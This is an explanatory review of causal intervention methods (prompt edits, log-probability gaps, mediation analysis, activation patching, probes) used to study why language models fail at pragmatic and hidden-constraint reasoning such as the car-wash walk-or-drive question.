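# Causal intervention methods for explaining errors in language-model reasoning

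## Pragmatic reasoning errors and how to test what causes them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing and then usually train it further (fine-tune it) to answer questions and follow instructions. People leave much unsaid when they write to a model, as they do with each other, and expect it to fill in the rest. This requires *pragmatic inference*, which means working out what a speaker means, or what a situation requires, beyond what the words literally state. Language models often fail at this, and their judgements can change after fine-tuning or longer reasoning.

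Researchers use causal intervention methods to find out why a language model makes reasoning errors. They change one thing, such as a phrase in the prompt, a set of numbers inside the model, or a sentence of its written reasoning. They keep everything else the same and measure how much the answer changes.

Two examples show the range of the problem. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car, and added, "The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In the second example, most listeners who hear "some students passed" conclude that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had passed.

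### Errors and shifts in judgement

"Walk" is an error. The user's goal settles which answer is right, and walking does not get the car washed.

"Some students passed" has two defensible readings. The *pragmatic reading* adds "not all", while the *literal reading* allows that all passed. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used test set for such sentences, which has two answer keys for this reason. "Not all" follows from "some" under the pragmatic key, but may be true or false under the logical key. A model that prefers one reading at first and the other after more reasoning has made no mistake. It shows a *shift in judgement*, which is a change in the answer a model prefers between two conditions, whether or not either answer is wrong.

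The wording of the question can determine whether an answer counts as an error. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that longer reasoning moves most of the models they tested towards the literal reading. They mainly asked what the speaker meant, but for comparison they also asked whether the sentence was true or false. The literal answer to the true-or-false question is strictly correct, so a pragmatic answer counts as an error.

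Even when a question has a right answer, one correct response is weak evidence of how the model reached it. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash to get the car washed, a model may answer "drive" because the car must be there, or because that is its usual reply to walk-or-drive questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues distinguish these explanations by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash. Walking is then the right answer, and a model that still answers "drive" was not basing its first answer on where the car needed to be. Two prompts that differ only in the feature under test form a *matched pair*, and nearly every experiment on these errors starts with one.

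### Four kinds of unstated meaning

A *scalar implicature* arises when a speaker picks a weaker word where a stronger one was available. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo left some of it. The listener reasons that a cooperative, well-informed speaker would have said "all" if "all" were true. Jeretič and colleagues stress that a speaker can take such an inference back by adding "in fact, Jo ate all of it", without contradicting the original sentence. Similarly, "or" suggests "not both", and "good" suggests "not excellent".

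A *presupposition* is something the speaker takes for granted. "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat. The usual test is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and see whether the assumption remains. "Did Jo's cat yawn?" still presupposes the cat. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo left some, but this isn't a presupposition, because "Did Jo eat some of the cake?" doesn't suggest it.

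An *indirect request* is phrased as something other than a request. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but a listener who replies "yes" and doesn't pass the salt has misunderstood it. Indirect answers are similar. In an example from Kou and colleagues, someone asked about leaving fingerprints replies "I wore gloves", which implies "no". That implication depends entirely on the context, whereas "some" suggests "not all" in most contexts unless something blocks it.

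A *hidden constraint* is an unstated requirement that decides the right answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues sort them into five families:

- presence: the object must be at the destination, as with the car wash
- capability: the chosen means cannot do the job
- validity: a precondition fails
- scope: the service does not offer what the user needs, as when a cheap copy shop cannot certify a document
- procedure: the plan misses a step or a time window

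In each case a prominent cue, such as a short distance or a low price, favours the wrong action. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built harder items in which the plan cannot work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The correct response is to point that out instead of calculating the cost. They kept items on which a strong model failed, so their failure rates are not estimates of how often models fail this way in everyday use.

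A linguist could fairly say that the car-wash question contains no implied meaning, since the user is not hinting at anything. Researchers have not settled on a label for this kind of problem. Wu and colleagues call it commonsense reasoning, while Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, call it pragmatic constraint reasoning. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, connects it to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The frame problem is that a reasoning system has no principled way of knowing which unstated facts matter. The car-wash question is still similar enough to cases of implied meaning for experiments, because in both, something absent from the text should affect the answer, and an experimenter can test whether it does and how.

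### What happens inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It then passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. A *hidden state* is the vector at one token position after one layer, and researchers also call its numbers activations. GPT-2 XL, which much of the early work used, has about 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers.

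Each layer adds two things to the hidden state it receives. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, slightly simplified, the state h at position i after layer l is

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The term a comes from *attention*. Each layer has several attention heads (25 in GPT-2 XL), and each brings in a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier positions. The term m comes from the *MLP block* (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the state at one position without access to the others.

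Information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones. If a prompt mentions washing the car before it gives the distance of 50 metres, the hidden states at the word "car" cannot encode that distance. Any information that affects the answer has to reach the last token, which is why many experiments examine or overwrite the hidden state there.

After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last token into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, then rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one. To write text, the system picks a token, appends it and repeats the computation. Reasoning models write reasoning text, called a *trace*, before the final answer, and each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it.

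### From a log-probability gap to a probability

Counting right and wrong answers hides most of the movement these experiments look for. Researchers prefer the *log-probability gap*, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of its rival:

g = log p(drive) − log p(walk)

With natural logarithms, the gap is in nats. A positive gap means the model gives the first answer a higher probability. When each answer is a single token, the gap equals the difference between their logits, because the rescaling affects both equally. Considering only these two answers, the probability of "drive" is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap.

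A gap of 1.4 nats makes "drive" about four times as probable as "walk" (e^1.4 ≈ 4.06), or about 80 to 20. A gap of zero is 50 to 50, a gap of −1.4 is 20 to 80, and a gap of 3 is about 95 to 5. Adding 1.4 nats to a gap of zero raises the probability of "drive" from 50% to 80%, but adding 1.4 nats to a gap of 3 raises it only from 95% to just under 99%. Measuring the gap shows that these two effects are the same size, while measuring probability makes the second look much smaller. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can reveal components that work against the correct answer.

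The sign of a published gap depends on the order of subtraction. Li, Zhang and colleagues subtract "drive" from "walk", so a positive gap in their work means the model favors "walk", the wrong answer. They also append a short marker ("Final:") to the prompt and compare the two words at that point. This measures the model's preference between two replies, which may differ from what the model would write if it generated its answer freely.

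### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose hidden states from the car-wash prompt differ so reliably from those of the gift-card prompt that a simple classifier (a *probe*) can tell from the state alone whether the car has to be present. The model still may not use this information to answer, because the prompt shapes both the hidden state and the answer. A state can therefore correlate perfectly with the answer without influencing it, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

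Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) argued in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that probes can detect information that a representation contains by coincidence and that the model never uses to make predictions. This distinction matters for hidden constraints. Li, Krishnan and Padman could decode the constraint from the hidden states of two models, but overwriting those states changed only one model's answers.

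A prompt normally determines the model's hidden state, but an intervention lets a researcher change the state while keeping the prompt the same. If the answer changes, the state has some influence on it. Language models are in one respect unusually good subjects for this, because a researcher can run the same model on the same prompt as often as needed and change one number between runs. By contrast, a doctor can never observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a drug.

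### Direct and indirect effects

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the definitions in 2001, building on earlier work in statistics. In his example, a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin acts on the disease too. Aspirin is a *mediator* because part of the drug's effect on the disease runs through it.

For a language model, the diagram connects the prompt, a chosen hidden state, and the answer with three arrows. One arrow runs from the prompt to the chosen state, and another runs from that state to the answer. The third runs from the prompt to the answer and represents every route that avoids the chosen state.

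The baseline is the gift-card prompt, and the change is the switch to the car-wash prompt. The outcome is g, the gap in favour of "drive".

- The *total effect* is the change in g when the prompt switches.
- The *indirect effect* is the change in g when the prompt stays at the baseline but the chosen hidden state takes the value it has under the car-wash prompt.
- The *direct effect* is the change in g when the prompt switches but the chosen hidden state stays at its baseline value.

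Suppose, using invented numbers, that g is −4 for the gift card and −1 for the car wash. The total effect is 3 nats, even though the model answers "walk" both times. Copying the one hidden state from the car-wash run into the gift-card run raises g to −2, an indirect effect of 2 nats. Running the car-wash prompt with that state held at its gift-card value gives −3.5, a direct effect of 0.5 nats. The two effects sum to 2.5 nats rather than 3 because components of a network can interact. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects nearly summed to the total in their own experiments, which they called surprising.

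### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two copying experiments test different things. Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the state is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the state is *necessary* to maintain it. In the invented example, copying the state recovers 2 of the 3 nats in the sufficiency test and removes 2.5 in the necessity test.

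Restoring a component can correct an answer even when damaging that component has no effect, and vice versa. If the model answers "drive" only when one component represents the errand and another represents where the car is, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Restoring only one achieves nothing, yet damaging either one destroys the answer. If two components each carry the whole requirement, restoring either is enough, and damaging only one changes nothing. A researcher who ran only the damage test would then wrongly dismiss both. Real models contain such backups: Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that take over a task when a researcher disables the head that normally performs it.

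"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A restored state changes the answer only because the later layers, which the experimenter left intact, can still use it.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used both copying and disabling tests. They concluded that a set of attention heads in Llama3-70B was both necessary and sufficient for continuing simple patterns such as ABA. The task used arbitrary tokens and had one correct continuation, which is more control than pragmatic tasks usually offer.

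### Where the methods came from

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020 to study gender bias in GPT-2. After the opening "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They then treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators. In the small version of GPT-2, on one of their datasets, changing 10 of the 144 heads had the same effect as changing all of them.

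Two years later Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing* to locate where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They ran each prompt three times. In the clean run, a prompt about the location of the Space Needle yields "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the words "Space Needle" to damage the prediction. In the last run, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the clean run to see how much of the prediction returned. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, since the model computes its answer from them.

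Researchers have since moved away from random noise because it can fail to disrupt the model and alters everything about the corrupted words at once. Heimersheim and Nanda instead recommend using a second prompt, chosen so that the two runs differ in one known respect, as the car wash and gift card prompts do.

### The kinds of evidence

Any method that touches hidden states requires access to a model's internals, which companies do not give for their closed models. Li, Krishnan and Padman, for example, tested the behaviour of 14 models but examined the hidden states of two. Most internal findings about pragmatic errors rest in the same way on one study and a few models with published weights. The available kinds of evidence, roughly in the order in which a researcher would gather them, are these:

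1. **Changing the prompt.** Which part of the input does the answer depend on? This measures total effects and works on closed models too.
2. **Reading hidden states with probes.** Is the relevant information present inside the model, and at which layer?
3. **Copying hidden states between prompts** (*activation patching*). Does a state from one prompt change the answer to another?
4. **Copying hidden states between a model and its fine-tuned version.** Where in the network does the change that training produced take effect?
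5. **Disabling, amplifying or steering.** Does the behaviour depend on a given component (*ablation* disables it), and does adding a chosen direction to the hidden states (*steering*) push the answer one way?
6. **Cutting and editing the trace.** At what point in the written reasoning does the preferred answer change, and does it change again if someone rewrites the text?

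## Changing the prompt: which part of the input drives the answer

The simplest intervention on a language model is to edit its prompt. This measures the total effect of the edited phrase, which is a necessary baseline for experiments inside the model. If the edit doesn't change the log-probability gap, there is no effect to trace through the hidden states, unless two opposing influences cancel out.

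### Replacing the errand or the distance

The car-wash prompt contains a distance, which favours walking, and an errand, which requires driving. A chat assistant's own explanation is a poor guide to which one decided its answer. In one reply that Wu and colleagues reproduce, the assistant gives reasons for walking and adds that only difficulty with walking would justify taking the car.

Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced each phrase in turn and measured how far the answer moved. They used seven models with published weights: five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. Each phrase had three replacements:

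| Phrase | Blank | Vaguer | Opposite implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| "get my car washed" | ___ | "take care of something" | "buy a coffee" |
| "just 100m away from my home" | ___ | "not far from my home" | "100km away from my home" |

All three edits to the distance moved all seven models towards "drive". Edits to the errand mostly had smaller effects, and the direction varied. If the need to bring the car had strongly favoured "drive", deleting the errand should have moved every model towards "walk".

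The sizes of these effects are much less dependable than their direction. In the six models that answered "walk" to the original question, the opposite-implication edit to the distance moved the gap about 9 to 38 times as far as the matching edit to the errand. With the vaguer phrases, the ratio was between 1.2 and 19. In the seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, the vaguer errand had about twice the effect of the vaguer distance. Any replacement removes one phrase and inserts another, so the measured effect reflects both changes. For example, 100 km is an extreme distance, while "not far" still means nearby. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore treat these results as a rough ranking and base their argument on a different experiment.

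### Sweeping the distance

In that experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues varied only the distance in the car-wash question, using 14 values from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked about going for coffee at the same distances. It makes sense to walk to get coffee nearby and drive if it is far away, but the car wash requires the car at any distance.

The two sets of answers form two curves. Let s(d) be log p(walk) − log p(drive) at distance d, so that a positive value favours walking. If the constraint settles the matter, s(d) for the car wash stays below zero at every distance and the curve is flat. If the constraint is only one more consideration, the model adds its effect to that of the distance:

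s_carwash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here δ is a negative constant. The car-wash curve then has the same shape as the coffee curve but sits lower.

The measured curves resembled the second case. All values of s in this table are in nats.

| Model | Coffee, s at 10 m | Car wash, s at 10 m | Average shift | First distance favouring "drive": coffee | First distance favouring "drive": car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
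| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the average shift of −2.0 divides the odds of "walk" by about seven. At 10 metres those odds are about 100 to 1 for coffee and about 15 to 1 for the car wash. The errand affects the answer, but too weakly to overturn the preference for walking. Distance also still matters, since the model switches to "drive" for the car wash only at 3 km. If the constraint determined the answer, distance would have no effect.

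GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that preferred "drive" on all six phrasings of the original question. The constraint produced almost the same average shift in Qwen3.5-27B, which preferred "walk" on all six. The two models differ in how strongly they initially favour walking. For a coffee 10 metres away, GPT-OSS-120B gives "walk" only about 71% against "drive", so a modest shift is enough to reverse its answer. Qwen3-4B had the largest shift and still answered "walk", though its scores are larger overall. The model with the weakest initial preference for walking therefore answered correctly, and the size of the constraint's effect did not predict which model would do so.

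The evidence against a flat curve is good, but the evidence for a constant shift is weaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the car-wash and coffee curves, but any two curves that fall with distance will correlate, even if one falls much faster. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves is 8.8 nats at 10 metres but averages 4.9. The coffee prompt also never mentions a car, so part of the shift may come from the word "car" rather than from where the car must be.

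GPT-OSS-120B is harder to judge. It favours "drive" for the car wash at every distance, as a model would if the constraint determined the answer, and its falling curve could reflect growing confidence. In a second scenario, about replacing a flat tyre, it slightly favours walking at 10 metres and switches to "drive" at 100 metres. The constraint again looks like an added consideration there, but the scenario is a poor test because the paper elsewhere uses driving on a flat tyre as an example of a plan that breaks a precondition.

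Two further sweeps show that a model can score perfectly even when it treats a constraint as just one consideration among others. One sweep varied a cheap shop's price from $0 to $500 when the shop could not provide the service the user needed. Five of six models chose the right shop at every price, but how strongly they favored one shop over the other still changed with the price, much as it did when the cheap shop could provide the service. The constraint outweighed the saving. A model with a perfect score on such a question could therefore still fail if the wrong option were more attractive.

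The same dependence appears when models write out full answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested 14 models on 19 scenarios, each with strong, medium and weak versions of the misleading cue. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue.

### Two opposite failures

A model can fail on hidden constraints by missing one that applies or by obeying one that doesn't. Most tests catch only the first failure, because they contain only questions where the constraint applies. For example, a model that always recommends driving would score 100% on a test where driving is always the correct answer.

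Li, Krishnan and Padman gave 14 models four versions of each of 100 scenarios:

- **Active:** the constraint applies but nobody states it.
- **Removed:** the constraint no longer applies, and the misleading cue stays.
- **Stated:** the active version plus one sentence that states the constraint.
- **Filler:** the active version plus a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place.

Their *Conservative Bias Index* is accuracy on the active version minus accuracy on the removed version. It is positive when a model applies a removed constraint more often than it misses an active one, and negative when the reverse is true. On car-wash questions, a model that always chose "drive" would score +1, and one that always chose "walk" would score −1.

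| Model | Active | Removed | Stated | Filler | Bias index | Stated minus filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.926 | 0.632 | +0.287 | +0.294 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.907 | 0.779 | 0.910 | 0.889 | +0.128 | +0.021 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.944 | 0.694 | −0.003 | +0.250 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.686 | 0.872 | 0.857 | 0.627 | −0.186 | +0.230 |

The index is 0.792 − 0.505 = +0.287 for Meta's Llama-4 and 0.686 − 0.872 = −0.186 for GPT-OSS-120B. On the active questions alone, Llama-4 scores almost 11 percentage points higher than GPT-OSS-120B. On the removed questions it scores almost 37 points lower, because it often recommends the cautious option when nothing requires it. Averaged over both versions, GPT-OSS-120B scores 0.779 and Llama-4 scores 0.649.

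Active accuracy overstates this average by half the index, which is about 14 points for Llama-4. The index measures which way a model leans, not its skill. A model that chose at random would score zero, and Qwen3-14B scores almost zero while getting nearly a quarter of each version wrong.

Li, Krishnan and Padman classify a model as over-applying constraints if its index is above +0.10 and as under-applying them if its index is below −0.10. Seven models over-applied constraints, and two, both from the GPT-OSS family, under-applied them. The remaining five were in between.

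### What the filler rules out

Accuracy often rises when the prompt states the constraint. The content of the added sentence may be responsible, but any extra sentence also lengthens the prompt and separates the distance from the question. The filler version has the same side effects without the content, so the difference in accuracy between the stated and filler versions measures the content's effect. That difference was 0.294 for Llama-4, which rules out added length as the explanation, but only 0.021 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

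However, the filler itself lowered accuracy in all 14 models. In Llama-4, accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.632, and this drop of 0.160 accounts for more than half of the 0.294 difference between stating the constraint and adding filler. Compared with the original question, stating the constraint raised Llama-4's accuracy by 0.134.

This also changes how to read the Gemini result. In Li, Krishnan and Padman's data, stating the constraint raised Gemini's accuracy by just 0.003. They take the result to show that extra text alone can account for a large apparent gain from a hint, but there was no large gain to account for.

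Li, Zhang and colleagues later wrote better fillers, which concern the same object as the stated constraint and have the same grammatical form. In a scenario about moving a couch, the stated version adds that the couch is "far too heavy to carry", and the filler adds that it has a light grey fabric cover. Across ten models, these fillers were nearly neutral, changing accuracy by between −0.023 and +0.001. Llama-4 still gained 0.161 from the content of the stated constraint, so the original conclusion about it holds, though the effect is roughly half as large.

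### When the pairs are not really matched

The removed versions have a similar problem. Li, Krishnan and Padman took their scenarios from an earlier benchmark. Li, Zhang and colleagues audited 100 of that benchmark's pairs and found that only 4 met their standard for a minimal edit. In one pair, the active prompt is about washing the car before a road trip tomorrow, and the removed prompt is about collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. The trip and the birthday are irrelevant to the constraint, but either could affect the answer.

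They then built 100 new pairs in which the two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp". Five people judged each version, and the set includes only pairs in which the edit reversed the action that at least four of them preferred. Ten models answered in July 2026 by choosing between two labelled options.

All ten models obeyed constraints that had been removed more often than they missed constraints that were present. Even GPT-OSS-120B, previously the clearest example of under-applying constraints, now tended to over-apply them. It scored 0.874 on the active versions and 0.763 on the removed ones, an index of +0.111.

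The new test changed the pairs, the answer format and the grading together, so it is unclear which change reversed the sign. Grading alone can have a large effect. When Li, Zhang and colleagues gave a grading model the constraint from the active version as background, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to removed questions as wrong. The grader for the earlier benchmark was told in its notes that the constraint was gone, so it probably erred far less. Still, human graders agreed with it less often on removed questions (75–87%) than on the others (89–97%).

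Both failures remain in the cleaner data, often within the same model. GPT-OSS-120B applied a nonexistent constraint in 19 of the 100 scenarios and missed a real one in 14. Misses were most common in scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. The ten models averaged 73% correct on these scenarios and at least 92% on every other kind of constraint. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, they chose "drive" only 46% of the time. Labelling a model as over-applying or under-applying constraints hides this difference between kinds of question.

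### Can prompts reveal unused knowledge?

Some researchers infer what a model knows from its behaviour alone. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 brainteasers by Yuzhe Tang, includes questions like the car wash, on which models averaged 40%. Tang attributes this to models that "know" a car must be present to be washed but fail to activate that knowledge. The low score fits this explanation, but it would also fit a model that had never learned the requirement in a usable form.

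In *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026) make a similar inference from a more informative experiment. They study *manner implicature*, in which unusual wording suggests an unusual situation. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he pressed the brake. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests a less direct method, such as throwing an obstacle into the road. The listener reasons that the speaker would have used the shorter sentence if Larry had simply braked.

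People make this distinction, at least when they choose descriptions. In experiments that the psychologist Phillip Wolff published in 2003, participants picked the longer form for about 85% of events in which something came between the cause and the result. For direct events, they picked the shorter form about 58% of the time.

Butnaru and colleagues wrote 188 items in the format of *natural language inference*, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral. For a premise such as "The chef caused the butter to melt", the hypothesis said that the chef did this either in a normal, direct way or in an unusual or indirect way. Under their answer key, the longer form ("caused the butter to melt") entails the unusual way and contradicts the normal way, the shorter form ("melted the butter") does the reverse, and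 "neutral" is never correct.

They gave Google's Gemini Flash-Lite three prompts:

- A plain instruction to classify the pair produced "neutral" on every item, for a score of 0%.
- An instruction to reason first, and to consider what a speaker would typically imply by that phrasing, produced 21.8%.
- A statement of the linguistic rule, with the two Larry sentences as worked examples, produced 100%.

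Butnaru and colleagues read the rise to 100% as consistent with the model having knowledge that it does not use by default. A simpler explanation is that the model followed the prompt, which states that the longer form implies an unusual manner and gives examples of both sentence types in the test. A model with no prior grasp of the distinction could score 100% this way, and a few lines of code could answer all 188 items by checking whether the premise contains "caused". Butnaru and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate prior knowledge from learning within the prompt.

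One way to separate the two would be to state the rule backwards, so that the longer form signals an ordinary cause. If the model then scored near 100% against a reversed answer key, it would be following whatever rule the prompt gave it, and the original 100% would not show what it had learned in training. Butnaru and colleagues suggest testing whether the rule carries over to manner implicatures in other constructions.

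The 21.8% result is better evidence, even though random guessing among three labels would score higher, because that prompt tells the model to think about phrasing without saying what the phrasing implies. The model recovered some of the entailments and mostly stayed with "neutral" where the answer key called for a contradiction. It therefore treated matching and mismatching pairs differently without being told the rule, which suggests some sensitivity to the wording, though far from a firm grasp of the rule.

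The score of 0% also needs careful interpretation. "Neutral" is the correct literal answer, because "Larry caused the car to stop" does not strictly entail that he did it in an unusual way. The answer key came from linguistic theory, and Butnaru and colleagues had no human annotators check it. Moving from "neutral" to the pragmatic answer is a shift between two defensible readings.

Experiments with the car wash question give stronger hints that models fail to use information they have. Jo asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several prompts. It never answered "drive" to the bare question. It did so only 6 times when the prompt added facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway, but 17 times when the prompt added no facts and made the model state its task before answering. Missing facts therefore can't be the main problem. In about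 a tenth of the failures, the model recommended walking even though it wrote that the car had to be at the car wash, and one reply told the user to drive through the wash bay on arrival.

Jo also challenged wrong answers by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" After failing the bare question, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. This follow-up nearly states the constraint, so it has the same weakness as the prompt that explained the rule about Larry. Jo calls it leading and suggests "Are you sure?" as a fairer test.

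### What editing the prompt cannot show

The effect of an edit can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested the successful instruction inside a working interview-coaching app's prompt of more than 60 lines. The instruction produced "drive" in 20 of 20 trials by itself, but in 0 or 6 of 20 inside the longer prompt, depending on the user profile. Each result is a valid total effect for the prompt in which it was measured.

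Even a perfectly matched pair does not show how the model reaches its answer internally. Li, Zhang and colleagues use their sweep to describe how the answer depends on the prompt, and they make no claim about the mechanism. At least two mechanisms could make the car-wash curve a lower copy of the coffee curve. The hidden states may encode the requirement clearly while later layers give it little weight, or they may encode it only faintly while later layers make full use of it. Two such models could give identical answers to every version of the prompt. Copying in a hidden state that encodes the requirement strongly would correct the answer of the model with the faint encoding but barely change the other's.

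## Reading hidden states with probes

A probe is the usual tool for finding out whether a model encodes a requirement clearly or only faintly. It predicts a property of the prompt from a single hidden state.

### How to train a probe

For the car-wash question, the property is whether the hidden constraint applies. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts, half with the constraint active and half with it removed, and label each one.
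2. From each run, save the hidden state at one layer and one token position, often the last token of the prompt.
3. Fit a logistic regression to most of the saved states.
4. Test it on states from scenarios that played no part in the fitting.

A logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

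p(active) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and w·h measures how far a state h lies along it. Training adjusts only these weights and the constant, not the language model.

The last step matters because a hidden state has thousands of numbers, while these experiments use a few hundred prompts. With more numbers than examples, a logistic regression can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The test prompts also have to come from scenarios that aren't in the training set. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the same precaution when they probed the hidden states of written reasoning. They never trained and tested a probe on states from the same piece of reasoning, because those states resemble each other.

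### Probes for hidden constraints

Li, Krishnan and Padman trained probes at every layer of two open-weight models to tell the active version of a scenario from the removed version. They divided the scenarios into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

| | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with the best probe | 27 | 20 |
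| Probe accuracy at that layer | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy difference between active and removed prompts | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Correlation with the answer at that layer | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Highest correlation at any layer | 0.242 | 0.302 |

Guessing would score 50%, and Li, Krishnan and Padman had set 80% in advance as the threshold for success. The result holds across many layers. Accuracy in Qwen3-14B is at least 90% from layer 16 onwards. In GPT-OSS-20B it stays between 86% and 88% from layer 4 onwards, and layers 7 and 20 tie for the best score.

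The probes were also more accurate than the models' own answers. Averaged over the active and removed versions, Qwen3-14B answered 76% of questions correctly and GPT-OSS-20B 82%. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the models encode the constraint but fail to use it. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any.

In their symmetry check, Li, Krishnan and Padman tested whether a probe was equally accurate on active and removed prompts. If a model registered a constraint when it applied but had no clear representation of its absence, that could explain why some models apply constraints that aren't there. The accuracies differed by only 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points, within the 5 points the researchers had allowed, so they ruled out this explanation.

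The check is weaker than it looks, because training a logistic regression on equal numbers of both versions pushes it towards equal accuracy on each, whatever the model represents. Such a probe will label about half the prompts "active". Suppose 100 of 200 prompts are truly active. If the probe labels exactly 100 prompts "active" but misses 6 of the truly active ones, it must also have labelled 6 removed prompts "active".

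### Constraint or wording?

The probe found the constraint 94.5% of the time, but this doesn't establish that the model represents the constraint, because the two sets of prompts the probe learned to separate also differ in wording. The scenarios came from the benchmark that Li, Zhang and colleagues later audited. In the pairs they checked, the two versions differed in length by 10.2 words on average, and turning one into the other took a median of 18 token edits.

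A probe could separate such prompts without any information about where the car has to be if the removed versions shared a pattern of phrasing, such as picking something up instead of having a job done. Anyone who rewrites a hundred scenarios to remove a constraint will probably reuse the same few substitutions. A probe that relied on these could still pass a test on unseen scenarios, because the same substitutions would appear there too.

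The probe's accuracy at each layer is weak evidence about whether it detects the prompt's wording or something the model has inferred. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy reaches 87.5% at layer 4 and barely improves over the next 20 layers. A model could plausibly have encoded a phrase like "gift card" by layer 4, but that seems early for it to have inferred what the errand requires. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy climbs more gradually, from 81.5% at layer 4 to 94.5% at layer 27, which fits better with inference across layers. Neither pattern is decisive, since differences in wording may also become easier to read in later layers.

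### What a control would have to do

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's high accuracy reveals something about the model or only shows that the probe has learned the task itself. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a *control task* in which each word gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. They reasoned that ELMo's states could not encode these made-up labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label.

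They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on real parts of speech and its accuracy on random ones *selectivity*. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real ones and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe containing a small neural network was about as accurate on the real ones, at 97.3%, but it also scored 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

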